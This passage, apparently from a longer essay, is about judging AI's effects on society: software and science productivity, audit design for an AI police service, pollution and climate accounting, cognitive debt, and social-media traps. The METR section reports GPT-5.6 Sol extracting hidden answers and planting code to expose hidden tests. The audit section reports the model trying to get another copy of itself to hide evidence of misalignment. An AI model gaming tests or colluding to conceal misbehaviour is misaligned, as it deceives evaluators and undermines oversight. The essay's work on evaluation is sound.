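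They also checked whether more software reached the public. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the middle of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in the Apple, Google or Chrome stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months went from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. An app that a teacher writes for her own class would count as a failure by this standard. The data also leave out software that companies use internally.

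The average gain per developer also differs from the gain in total output, which matters more for judging society as a whole. Demirer and colleagues illustrate the difference with one developer who goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another who goes from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises only about 11%, from 101 commits to 112. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues examined over 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. The two studies cover different tools, periods and groups of developers, so their results needn't contradict each other.

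Scientists can also become more successful individually without science as a whole making more progress. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* accepted for publication, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But the range of topics scientists studied narrowed as work with AI moved towards areas rich in data, and that work led to less follow-on research.

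A university that counted papers would encourage all its scientists to use AI, and each might benefit, but the narrowing is visible only across the whole field. Some of the individual advantage may also reflect who adopts AI, since ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories probably do so sooner. And narrower science isn't necessarily worse, because progress may be easiest in areas rich in data. To find out, an assessor would have to check whether the papers led to treatments or better theories.

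### Scoring the same test again

Sometimes the result depends mostly on how the examiner treats cheating. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than it had seen from any public model on the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests (METR, 2026).

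| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Too far beyond the range of the tasks to be reliable |

The same attempts therefore produce estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20. The lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Counting cheating as failure shows what the model achieves within the rules, while counting it as success is closer to what a customer would see if she checked only that the tests had passed. Discarding the attempts with cheating is less neutral than it sounds, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks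 that mattered most. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so there were few long tasks to begin with.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI. It also took some comfort from how openly the model had misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour too. If a later model seemed to misbehave much less, METR might be more worried, since the model could have learnt to hide it. A fall in detected cheating therefore doesn't prove that there is less cheating.

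### Whether people notice and stop

Sceptics of Christiano's scenario have argued that people notice when a proxy goes wrong and stop using it. George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm for optimisation in the 1940s, told his wife that he would eat whatever diet an IBM computer calculated. The first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and chose a sensible diet himself. On this view, people will try AI on everything, find out where it fails and keep it where it works.

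Somebody noticed the bad proxy in every case in this section, so we can't tell from these cases how many others went unnoticed. It is also harder to stop using a bad proxy than to notice it. Stopping was easy for Dantzig, who could read the menu before dinner, would have had to drink the vinegar himself, and needed nobody's permission to change the plan. On Twitter, by contrast, readers put up with the angry tweets while the company benefited from the extra time they spent on the site.

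Platforms change their objectives. When Stuart Russell blamed click-maximising algorithms for making people more extreme, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, reportedly replied that Facebook had changed this some time earlier. By 2021 TikTok was predicting how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it, and Twitter's ten signals went well beyond clicks. These are probably better proxies than clicks, since few people spend two minutes on a post that disappoints them at once, but they all still measure engagement. Milli and colleagues say that platforms rarely have survey answers or similar signals to rank by. Christiano expected people to patch their proxies this way at first, and a sceptic would too, so we can't tell from these changes who is right.

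Another objection was that companies were already using machine learning widely by the end of the 2010s, yet there was no evidence of the problem. That is harder to maintain now, because the Twitter audit found that the algorithm selected political tweets its users liked less, and the Claude study found higher approval where the AI had misled people. But most of the measured effects are small or rare, and the software results come from a bottleneck, an old economic problem. Defenders of the scenario can reply that it describes a world where AI runs nearly the whole economy, so a lack of early evidence means little. That is fair, but it also means that the early evidence that does exist gives the scenario little support.

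Sceptics have also asked why ease of measurement should matter more than other things machine learning needs, such as large amounts of data. A country's GDP is easy to measure, but it provides only a few hundred data points, too few to train a large model. The finding that science is moving towards data-rich areas fits this objection. If the sceptics are right, an assessor should also look for neglect where success is easy to measure but examples are scarce, as with a rare disease that has a reliable blood test.

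### A procedure for the assessor

Suppose the invented city wants to know whether its AI police service is reducing crime. Before the service starts, the city should *keep some indicators out of every target*. For example, it could pay a survey firm to ask residents each year whether they have been robbed, and ban using the answers to set budgets, pay or the AI systems' rewards.

An indicator is useful only if people act on it, but acting on it can turn it into a target. If the council renews the contract only when the survey results are good, the supplier has a reason to improve them by any available means. The council could reduce this risk by using a bad result only to open an investigation, and by changing some of the questions every year. AI systems might still discover the questions, much as GPT-5.6 Sol found hidden tests. If another AI system writes the survey or analyses the replies,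 the police systems may be able to learn from it what the survey will count.

Once the service is running, the city should audit random samples of case files. If the systems falsify 1% of files, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false file. Rarer problems need larger samples, about 4,000 files for one as rare as severe potential for distorted beliefs was in the Claude study.

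An AI auditor could read that many files cheaply, but it might miss the same errors as the systems it audits. If it missed nine false files in ten, the sample of 300 would have to grow to about 3,000, and if it missed all of them, no sample would be large enough. It could also help conceal false files. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which its model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR also saw the model reason about being tested, so auditors should draw their samples from ordinary work and not announce which files they will inspect.

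The city also needs to *compare with groups without the system*. It could divide itself into 40 districts, choose 20 at random for the AI service and leave the others with human officers. If robbery falls by 15% in the first group and 12% in the second, the estimated effect of the AI service is about 3 percentage points. That estimate could be too high if the service has pushed robbers into neighbouring districts with human officers, raising robbery there. The city should therefore also track total robberies across all 40 districts.

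Comparison groups disappear as AI spreads, which is why Demirer and colleagues had to take theirs from the previous year. The city therefore has to reserve some "human" districts in advance and resist pressure to end the trial early. It should also check which tools those districts use. If their officers rely on AI to write reports, or the same AI auditor assesses both groups, a shared error could cancel out and not show up in the comparison.

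Some harms take years to appear, so the assessor should record people's first answers and ask again later. A resident who praises the service after a month may feel differently after trying to appeal against one of its decisions. In the Claude study, though, most users who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them, so asking the same people twice is not enough. The assessor should also ask relatives and neighbours, and compare what people believe with the facts. AI interviewers could nudge people towards contentment, and an AI system that summarised the earlier answers could make them sound more like the new ones, so the original recordings should be kept where the system cannot edit them. The drawback of waiting is that the city may have replaced the AI service with a new version by the time the second answers arrive.

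Finally, the assessor should *check who controls the measurement*: who pays for it, who holds the raw data and who can stop publication. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR says that it changed no conclusions because of the review, which it understood to be about confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Similarly, Anthropic's staff had access to conversations that no outsider could have studied on the same scale. Excluding everyone connected to the company would often mean having no data, so it is more practical to insist that outsiders can repeat the analysis and publish their findings.

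If the auditor is an AI system, whoever trained it and can update it also has control over it. The city could use a model from a different developer, though the two models may have similar training data and therefore similar faults. The city could also hide 100 files it knows are false among the real ones. If the auditor finds 60, it is probably missing about 40% of similar files, unless it can tell which ones the city planted. Human inspectors should then recheck a random selection of its verdicts, including files it passed. Rechecking works only while the city still employs people who can tell from a case file that something is wrong.

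## Counting costs that have no price

Suppose checks confirm that nobody has tampered with the income figures and that people on the AI path really do produce 432 per head after 30 years. That output may still have come with harms the figure leaves out, such as dirtier air or lost skills. The Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* recounts that Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of American national income, told Congress in 1934 that one could scarcely infer a nation's welfare from them.

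### Subtracting the damage

The most direct correction is to put a price on the damage and take it away from output. Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011), in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, did this for American air pollution in 2002. For each industry they calculated

gross external damage = Σ (damage from one more ton × tons emitted)

with the sum taken over every pollutant and place. To price a ton of sulphur dioxide from one power station, they ran a model of the whole country's emissions, added one ton at that station and recalculated the harm to health, crops, timber, buildings and views. They repeated this for six pollutants at 10,000 sources.

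The total was $184 billion. GDP, the market value of everything a country produces in a year, was about $10.5 trillion in 2002, according to Conversable Economist's *Costs of Air Pollution in the U.S* (2011), so the damage was a little under 2% of it. In seven industries, however, the damage exceeded value added, which is what an industry's output is worth minus the materials and services it buys. For coal-fired power, the ratio of damage to value added was between 0.8 and 5.6, so it was contributing much less than it seemed to. Americans still would not have been better off without electricity, because the accounts value it at its price and many households would have paid far more than that for it.

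Most of the damage came from early deaths, so the total depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. Muller and colleagues used $6 million, the average of 28 earlier studies, and also tried $2 million and $10 million. In their main estimate, a young person's death counts for more than an old person's because more years of life are lost. They call this assumption controversial and test the alternative.

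An assessor who copies the method must not count the same damage twice. If smoke from a power station ruins a berry crop, fewer berries reach the market and GDP is already lower. The accounts record the loss under farming instead of power generation, but the national total is right. If the smoke gives the berry farmer bronchitis, GDP leaves out most of the harm. The assessor should therefore subtract the harm from bronchitis from GDP, but not the lost berries. The amount to subtract is the *net* external damage, which is the damage minus whatever the power station has paid for pollution taxes or permits, because those payments already appear among its costs.

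Suppose unpriced damage of all kinds in the invented economy is 5% of output today, and that it stays at 5% on the slower path but rises to 30% on the AI path.

| | Today | Slower path, year 30 | AI path, year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per head | 100 | 181 | 432 |
| Damage as a share of output | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| Output after damage | 95 | 172 | 302 |

The AI path is still well ahead. It would fall behind the slower path only if its damage exceeded about 60% of output, and behind today's condition only if its damage exceeded 78%. But the damage has grown 26-fold while output has grown about fourfold, and it cancels out nearly half of the extra output that AI produced. Growth after damage averages 3.9% a year instead of 5%.

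The adjustment can also raise the growth rate above the official figure, if damage shrinks as a share of output. Muller later applied the method to 2002, 2005 and 2008, comparing growth with and without the damage. A 2019 study by Tschofen, Azevedo and Muller found that damage from American air pollution fell by about a fifth between 2008 and 2014, while output grew. An AI-optimised society that cleaned up its power stations would deserve credit for it, but GDP alone would reflect very little of the improvement.

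### From output to welfare

Output after damage is still a measure of production. Two people can have the same income and very different lives if one of them dies at 60 or works every weekend. The economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow, in *Beyond GDP?* (2016), combined several of these things into one number. Leaving out some details, the value of a life in a given country is

e × [b + ln c + v(l) − σ²/2]

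where e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v(l) is the value of leisure and σ² measures how unequally people share consumption. The constant b sets how much it is worth to be alive at all. To compare two countries, Jones and Klenow ask by what proportion they would have to cut an average American's consumption to make her life no better than a life in, say, France. This proportion gives France's "consumption-equivalent" welfare. French income per head was about 67% of the American level, but French welfare was about 92%, because the French lived longer, had more free time and were more equal.

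The formula helps to value medical knowledge, one of AI's most plausible benefits. People can use a published discovery without paying what it is worth to them, so it may have little effect on GDP. Suppose everyone in the invented economy lives to 80, today's income counts as 1, b is 5, and leisure and inequality stay the same. If better medicine gives people on the AI path four more years, this is worth as much to them as raising their income after damage from 302 to about 410. If they instead lived seven and a half years less than people on the slower path, they would be worse off despite their wealth.

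These results are sensitive to the choice of b. If the 30% damage already includes deaths from pollution, including them again as lower life expectancy would count them twice. A society on the slower path could also copy a treatment that others discovered, in which case the gain should be counted for both paths.

### Whether the gains can last

A farmer who sells his topsoil has an excellent year. Output, and even consumption-equivalent welfare, would record the good year and miss the loss of soil. *Inclusive wealth* is a measure designed to catch this. It adds up everything a society can use to produce wellbeing in future:

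W = (p₁ × produced capital) + (p₂ × human capital) + (p₃ × natural capital)

Produced capital includes machines and buildings, human capital includes education and health, and natural capital includes forests and fisheries. Each p is a "shadow price", meaning the wellbeing that one more unit would bring, now and later, whatever the market charges for it. A society's gains are sustainable if W per head doesn't fall. Partha Dasgupta's 2021 review of the economics of biodiversity for the British Treasury reported that between 1992 and 2014 the world's produced capital per head doubled and its human capital per head rose by about 13%, but its natural capital per head fell by nearly 40%.

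Whether that was a good trade depends on the shadow prices, which get harder to estimate as a stock runs down. A country's last forest is worth more than a hundredth of the value of a hundred forests. AI also makes human capital harder to value. Statisticians often value it by what people earn, so if machines push wages down, measured human capital falls even if people are as skilled as before. Statisticians can also overvalue it, for example by counting an accountant's 20 years of schooling and experience when she may no longer be able to check a balance sheet without help.

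In May 2025, the UN Secretary-General appointed the independent High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP to recommend a limited set of indicators that go beyond GDP. Its report, *Counting What Counts* (7 May 2026), proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators covering current wellbeing, equity and inclusion, and sustainability, along with principles such as peace and human rights. The Tribune's *UN panel urges countries to move beyond GDP as sole measure* says that the sustainability indicators would track social and institutional capital as well as the three kinds in the formula above. When the Secretary-General presented the dashboard, he said that nobody should judge AI "by its effect on GDP alone" (printed in the Daily Tribune's *Bring the GDP Dashboard’s indicators to life* (2026)).

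Governments have committed to little so far. According to the United Nations, member states questioned the experts on 22 June and discussed the scope of formal talks a week later. The next step is to agree on a plan in the General Assembly. If 20 indicators were better on the AI path and 11 were worse, even an agreed dashboard would show where the trouble was but have no rule for deciding whether the path was better overall. That makes a verdict harder to reach, but it also means nobody can hide a collapse in trust behind a rise in income.

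### The climate bill

Climate change is one of the few side effects of AI whose total cost has been estimated. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds an AI sector to DICE, a widely used model of how the economy and the climate affect each other. It considers one future in which AI raises growth modestly, as computers and the internet did, and another in which AI's effect is as large as that of an industrial revolution.

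| | Modest growth from AI | Industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in income per head by 2100 (1.8% without AI) | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Extra warming by 2100 under today's weak climate policy | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Share of AI's gains lost to climate costs under that policy | About a fifth | About a quarter |
| The same with the best carbon tax | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| The same with warming limited to 2°C | 10.6% | 3.0% |

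In the modest future, the extra emissions in 2100 come more from a bigger economy than from computing, but in the other future computing adds nearly twice as much as the rest of the economy. Ye and colleagues also count the emissions that AI helps to cut, for instance by running equipment more efficiently. To cancel out the remaining increase, such applications would have to lower the carbon intensity of the whole economy by about 28% in the modest future and 90% in the other. Ye and colleagues think the 90% cut is probably unrealistic.

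The climate costs are large but smaller than AI's benefits. The published figures imply that, before climate costs, AI is worth a permanent rise in consumption of about 8% in the modest future and 87% in the other, compared with a world without AI. Under weak policy, these costs would reduce the gains to roughly 6% and 64%.

These numbers depend on several assumptions. Ye and colleagues assume that AI could eventually remove up to 42% of climate damage by helping people adapt, for example through better flood warnings, and that it reaches half of this potential by 2050. Without this unpriced benefit, the climate loss in the modest future would be 2.7% of consumption instead of 1.6%. They set the AI sector's initial emissions at 220 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, based on published estimates that range from 38 to 330 million. They also assume a single representative household, so a shareholder's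 gain can make up for a flooded farmer's loss. When they varied the assumptions, the results depended less on those about AI than on how much warming reduces output.

A comparison with the invented economy is rough, because Ye and colleagues add up welfare over the very long run and the example looks at year 30. But if AI's climate damage in that economy equalled a quarter of AI's extra output, total damage on the AI path would be about 17%. The example's 30% therefore rests on the assumption that AI's other uncompensated effects on people are together about as harmful as its climate damage.

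### How far such estimates can be out

The *social cost of carbon* is the damage done by one more ton of emissions, and economists have argued about it for decades. In 2011 Muller and colleagues used a central value of $27 per ton of carbon (about $7 per ton of carbon dioxide) and thought the true value might be anywhere from a quarter of that to more than double. The version of DICE that Ye and colleagues started from gives $84 per ton of carbon dioxide for 2025. Inflation and the later date explain some of the increase, but far from all of it. Rival schools of economists don't explain the rest, because William Nordhaus worked on both estimates.

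Official American figures have varied even more. The first Trump administration used values between about $1 and $7, while the Environmental Protection Agency adopted $190 in 2023. They disagreed mainly about whether to count harm to foreigners and how much to discount the future, questions that no measurement can answer. At a discount rate of 7%, one of those the Trump administration used, harm a century away counts for about 0.1% of its full value, compared with 14% at a rate of 2%.

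Assumptions about AI can have similarly large effects. Under weak climate policy, Ye and colleagues estimate the social cost of carbon in 2100 at $376 if AI brings modest growth and $4,107 if it brings an industrial revolution.

An assessor can't remove this uncertainty but can test whether it changes the verdict. If the true damage in the invented economy is twice the estimate, it is 10% on the slower path and 60% on the AI path. That leaves 163 and 173, so the AI path is still just ahead. If the true damage is three times the estimate, the figures are 154 and 43, and the AI path is far behind. An error that large is plausible, because carbon is one of the most carefully studied externalities in economics and its price has still changed by more than a factor of three. The verdict is therefore unreliable, though it would be much more reliable if the estimated damage on the AI path were 10%.

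### Electricity, water and skills

Data centres also affect the people who live near them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes a part of Ohio where a utility told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. In some places, residents have reported changes in water pressure that interrupted their supply.

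Most of the $27 is a transfer, so the whole amount should not be subtracted from national output. When a new customer bids up the price of electricity, households lose but the companies that sell it gain, and the accounts include both. This may be unfair, and a measure that gives weight to distribution would include it. Real waste occurs when utilities overestimate demand. If a utility builds lines for ten data centres and only six arrive, regulators may let it recover the cost of the unused lines from its other customers. Ohio has responded by making large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, whether they use it or not.

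Lost skills are harder to see on a bill. Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, offers a theory of how they might become an externality. In normal times a worker produces

k × G(a)

where k is her ability to reason unaided and a is the share of the hard thinking that she hands to AI. G rises with a, so she gets more done by handing over more. But k shrinks if she doesn't practise, and she builds up a "debt", b, of work that she could not have checked or reproduced herself. The debt costs nothing until the AI fails or meets a problem beyond its abilities. Her output then drops by an amount proportional to b and to the severity of the failure.

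A radiologist who takes this risk with her own career bears some of the harm herself, but Meng identifies three harms to other people. Her hospital becomes more likely to fail at the same moment as every other hospital that uses the same software. One fewer person can catch errors for everybody else. And because she reads more scans, her colleagues must read more to keep up, which pushes them to rely on AI too.

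People in the model also grow more confident as the danger grows, because they judge the risk by how often they have seen a failure. If someone first estimates a 10% chance of failure each year, and lowers her estimate by a tenth after every year without one, she will put it at 3.5% after ten such years. Meanwhile, the true risk has risen because everyone has been handing over more of their work.

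Meng's paper is preliminary and purely theoretical, so it describes how such a loss could happen but not how large it is. Some of its conclusions are close to its assumptions. Meng assumes that the debt grows faster than skill decays, and that AI gets worse as people rely on it more, whereas so far AI has improved as its use has spread. The evidence cited for the theory includes a 2023 experiment in which consultants with AI did worse than those without it on a problem outside the AI's abilities. That shows people trusting AI too much on one occasion, not that they had lost the ability to work without it. To measure the loss, researchers would have to test the same people without AI every few years.

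### Free services and a collective trap

Many digital services are free, so GDP leaves out most of what people get from them. Economists often estimate this benefit by asking how much they would have to pay someone to give up the service. If a student wants at least $20 to go without a free chatbot for a month, they count $20 as her benefit for that month. Over a year she gains $240 that doesn't appear in the national accounts. Across a few billion users of AI, such benefits could be enormous and might outweigh much of the damage.

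Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found a serious problem with this reasoning. In an experiment with real money, they asked more than 1,000 American college students to name the lowest payment they would accept to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks. The researchers would later draw an offer at random, and a student got it only if her earlier answers showed that she would accept it. This gave her a reason to answer honestly, because inflating her figure could only lose her an offer she would have liked.

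The researchers then asked how much students would want to be paid to deactivate if everyone else in the study at their university was also being asked to. Finally, they asked about switching off the platform for all participants at once. Students could say either how much they would need to be paid or how much they would pay to make it happen.

| Average value of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
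|---|---|---|
| Users, if only they quit | $55 | $47 |
| Users, if others are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Users, if all participants quit together | −$24 | −$6 |
| Users and non-users, if all participants quit together | −$43 | −$9 |

On average, students who used TikTok wanted $55 to give it up alone, but would have paid $24 for everyone, themselves included, to lose it. The first answer compares using TikTok with being left out while friends use it, and the second compares it with a campus where nobody does. Together, the answers suggest that, compared with a world without TikTok, the average user is about $24 worse off if she stays and would be about $79 worse off if she alone left. So she stays, and an economist who relied on the usual measure, which is the first answer alone, would record a benefit of $55 instead of a loss of $24.

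The platforms also harm people who don't use them. Among students without TikTok, 83% would have paid something to have it switched off for everyone, as would 56% of those without Instagram. Among users who wanted a platform gone but stayed on it, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason. For comparison, the researchers also asked about a maps app, and only 5% of students wanted to live in a world without it.

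Users disagreed more than the averages suggest. About 40% of TikTok users and just over half of Instagram users would not have paid anything for a collective shutdown. The answers about TikTok are a little hard to reconcile, since 60% of its users put a negative value on it when everyone would quit for four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Perhaps some people would like a month's break together but would want TikTok back afterwards. College students may also be unusually worried about being left out, and the researchers call for studies of other groups. Some of the researchers disclose an interest in the result, having founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media.

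AI services are not necessarily traps of the same sort. A person who asks a chatbot about a rash is more like a user of maps. But Meng's radiologist, who relies on AI because her colleagues' output has gone up, is more like a user of TikTok. So, perhaps, is a graduate who has AI write 200 job applications because every other applicant's AI sends 200. An assessor could ask these users the same three questions. If a firm will pay $1 million for an AI system when its rivals have one, this doesn't show that the industry is $1 million per firm better off.

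The trap also lets a company attract users by making life without its product worse, rather than by making the product better. Bursztyn and colleagues' *Product market traps in social media* (2026) gives the examples of TikTok, which hides comments from people without an account, and X, which blocks them from reading full threads. An AI system rewarded for the number of users could find many more tricks like these.

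### Making people pay for the damage

Economists' standard remedy for an externality is a corrective tax, often called a Pigouvian tax after Arthur Pigou. It equals the damage from one more unit of the harmful activity. Suppose an hour of computing does $10 of damage to the neighbours. Without a tax, a firm will run a job that earns it $8 an hour, although society loses $2. With a $10 tax, it will drop that job but still run one that earns $12. The government doesn't have to decide which jobs are worthwhile. The tax also adds the damage to the firm's costs, which makes the ordinary accounts more accurate.

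A tax of this kind need not hold AI back. Ye and colleagues found that policies to limit warming made it worthwhile to invest more in AI, because the investment earns a better return in a less damaged economy. If AI brings an industrial revolution, the best share of output to invest in it by 2100 is 5.1% under weak climate policy and 12.7% if the world keeps warming below 2°C.

The government can measure the carbon it taxes, but other harms are harder to measure. Faivre and Cen point out that utilities already meter electricity, but that it is difficult to separate AI's share. A search engine, for example, may indirectly produce data that trains an AI model. Companies might also move their computing to wherever the tax is lowest, and the damage would move with it. Whoever pays the tax may pass the cost on to someone else, such as a small firm that rents the computing. The choice of what to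 tax also matters, because companies will try to reduce whatever is taxed. A tax on electricity used encourages efficiency, while a tax on capacity reserved encourages steadier demand.

Meng proposes a tax on AI use that rises with society's total cognitive debt relative to its remaining skill. Nobody in the model can observe that ratio, and a finance ministry probably couldn't either. The tax would also have to spare people who use AI as a tutor, since they are building their skills, but it may be hard to distinguish them from people who use it as a ghostwriter.

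Each social media user makes the platform better for other users and worse for people who stay away, so a small tax that makes some users quit helps non-users and hurts the users who remain. Bursztyn and colleagues calculate that a tax heavy enough to make all the students in their study quit would leave those students better off on average. They don't recommend this, because it would harm everyone who likes the platforms. They prefer rules against features designed to make non-users feel left out, and ways for groups to agree on limits. They also suggest a moderate tax as a possibility, but companies could undo any tax by paying users to stay.

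Even a perfect corrective tax doesn't compensate the people harmed unless the government passes the money on to them. The firm in the example would pay the treasury $10 an hour, and its neighbours would still hear the noise.

### Losses that resist a price

Some of what people might lose on the AI path has no sensible price. Muller and colleagues could price a ton of sulphur dioxide because one ton more or less changes very little, and because doctors know roughly what it does to the lungs. Trust between neighbours, a sense that one's work matters, and a say in how society is run can't be measured in units like tons. People also can't buy a little more trust for themselves because, like the students on their campus, they can only have it together.

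The value people put on such things depends on who is assumed to own them. A resident who has to pay to keep her influence over the council can offer no more than she has, but if somebody has to pay her to give it up, she may refuse any sum. In the unequal version of the invented economy, nine people with incomes of 100 could never outbid the tenth, who has 3,420. In a survey of willingness to pay, influence would therefore appear to be worth most to the person who already had most of it. People who are used to having no say may also ask for very little to go on without one.

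A price also implies that enough of something else would make up for the loss. The floors in Ruan's theory of value rule this out, and so do the safeguards in Ruan, Teubner and Bremen's *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026). Similarly, Faivre and Cen think harms to people's rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be poor candidates for taxation. A firm that has paid a tax on discrimination might reasonably think it had bought permission to discriminate.

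If an assessor leaves a loss unpriced, the total in practice counts it as zero. To avoid this, the assessor can work out how large the unpriced losses would have to be to change the verdict. In the invented economy, people on the AI path have 302 per head left after damage, compared with 172 on the slower path. The unpriced losses would have to be worth 130 per head, or 43% of the AI path's figure, to cancel that lead. The assessor can then ask the people who would live with the result whether they would give up 43% of that income to keep the trust, meaning and influence they would have had on the slower path. Some would say yes at once and others would think the idea absurd. Their answers would show whether the case for the AI path depends on ignoring what they value, even though the answers wouldn't set a price on it.

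## What the long record of capitalism shows

Capitalism is the longest-running case of a society steered largely by a proxy. Britain and most of the world have had 250 years of growth, led by firms that pursue a measurable target, profit. Nobody asked the British of 1770 how much of that income they would give up to keep their trust in their neighbours or their say over their work. Clarke asked whether capitalism's damage becomes catastrophic or whether growth brings the technology to make up for it in time. So far people have repaired many of the harms, often after a generation or more, but some of the largest are still growing.

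### Wages in industrial Britain

Friedrich Engels complained in 1845 that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, found that pay had fallen behind output in the decades before Engels wrote, but caught up later in the century.

| Growth per year in Britain | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
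| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

A labourer who started work at 15 in 1800 could have reached 45 without seeing average pay rise, although output per worker grew by about a fifth in that time.

Allen attributes the pause to the new technology, which increased the demand for capital. The rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late 18th century to over 20% in the middle of the 19th. In his model people save out of income from property, so higher profits paid for more mills and railways. Once there was enough capital for the technology, wages rose along with output. On this account the market both caused and ended the pause, but some people spent their whole working lives in it.

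Other historians doubt that the pause was so severe. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, point out that most estimates multiply a day's pay by a guess at the number of days worked. They instead used the pay of workers hired by the year, and found higher incomes during the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Gregory Clark is even more optimistic. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, compares these estimates with Charles Feinstein's standard wage series and corrects Allen's figure for output.

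| Growth in Britain, 1780 to 1840 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, Allen's method corrected by Crafts | 39% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay data with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

If Clark is right, there was no pause in wage growth. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two higher wage estimates, but he rejects much of Allen's account. Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell from 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, while Crafts estimates that it rose to 60%.

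Allen and Crafts disagree because they divide the same pay by different prices. Allen used the prices of what workers bought. Crafts used the prices of what Britain produced, including the cotton cloth it exported, which was getting much cheaper. A mill worker's wages could therefore be worth more and more cloth but buy hardly any more bread. Profits took a larger share of national income, but on Crafts's figures the increase came out of landlords' share.

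The choice of baseline matters here too. Between 1770 and 1820 real wages rose by only 11.6%, or about 0.2% a year. But the population was growing more than twice as fast as the pre-industrial economy could have supported without wages falling. Crafts estimates that in earlier times this extra growth would have cut real wages by about 25%. On that estimate, real wages in 1820 were about 50% higher than they would have been without industrialisation. This comparison overstates the benefit of industrialisation if industrialisation also caused the population growth.

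Wages that have caught up with output can fall behind it again. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021), Allen finds that Britain and America entered a second long period of flat average wages and growing inequality after 1970, while output per worker kept rising.

### How long people lived

Life expectancy captures something that wages miss. A presentation published by the Bank of England gives these figures for life expectancy at birth in England and Wales, in years.

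| | 1811–20 | 1861–70 |
|---|---|---|
| London | 36.0 | 37.7 |
| Large towns | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Small towns | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| Countryside | 43.3 | 46.5 |
| England and Wales | 41.1 | 41.2 |

Life expectancy rose in every kind of place, yet the national average hardly changed in 50 years, probably because people left the countryside for towns where life expectancy was more than ten years lower. Manchester grew from 75,000 people in 1801 to 351,000 in 1871. An official who looked at any one town could have reported progress, even though a family that moved there for better pay might have lost more of its children.

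By almost any standard of value, the later improvement was enormous. Our World in Data's compiled estimates show that in 1800 more than four in ten of the world's children died before the age of five, and fewer than one in 25 do now. Average life expectancy has risen from about 30 years to 73.

It is less clear how much of this improvement is due to capitalism. In 1975, the demographer Samuel Preston compared countries' incomes and life expectancies, and found that people in the 1960s were living much longer than people in equally rich countries had in the 1930s. He attributed 75% to 90% of the world's gain in life expectancy over those three decades to factors other than each country's own income, such as vaccines and malaria control. But vaccines require laboratories and factories, which economic growth can help fund, so Preston's calculation doesn't fully separate the effects of growth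 from those of public health.

### Extreme poverty

Sullivan and Hickel (2023), in *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, examine wages, human height and mortality around the world since the 16th century, when they say capitalism began. They find that significant progress began only in the 1880s in north-west Europe and in the mid-20th century elsewhere. In parts of South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America, some measures declined before then and have still not recovered.

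Sullivan and Hickel dispute the claim that around 90% of people lived in extreme poverty before the 19th century and that capitalism lifted them out of it. They object that this claim relies on national accounts and on exchange rates that don't properly capture access to essential goods. For example, a villager who loses the use of common land and takes a job may have a higher income but less food.

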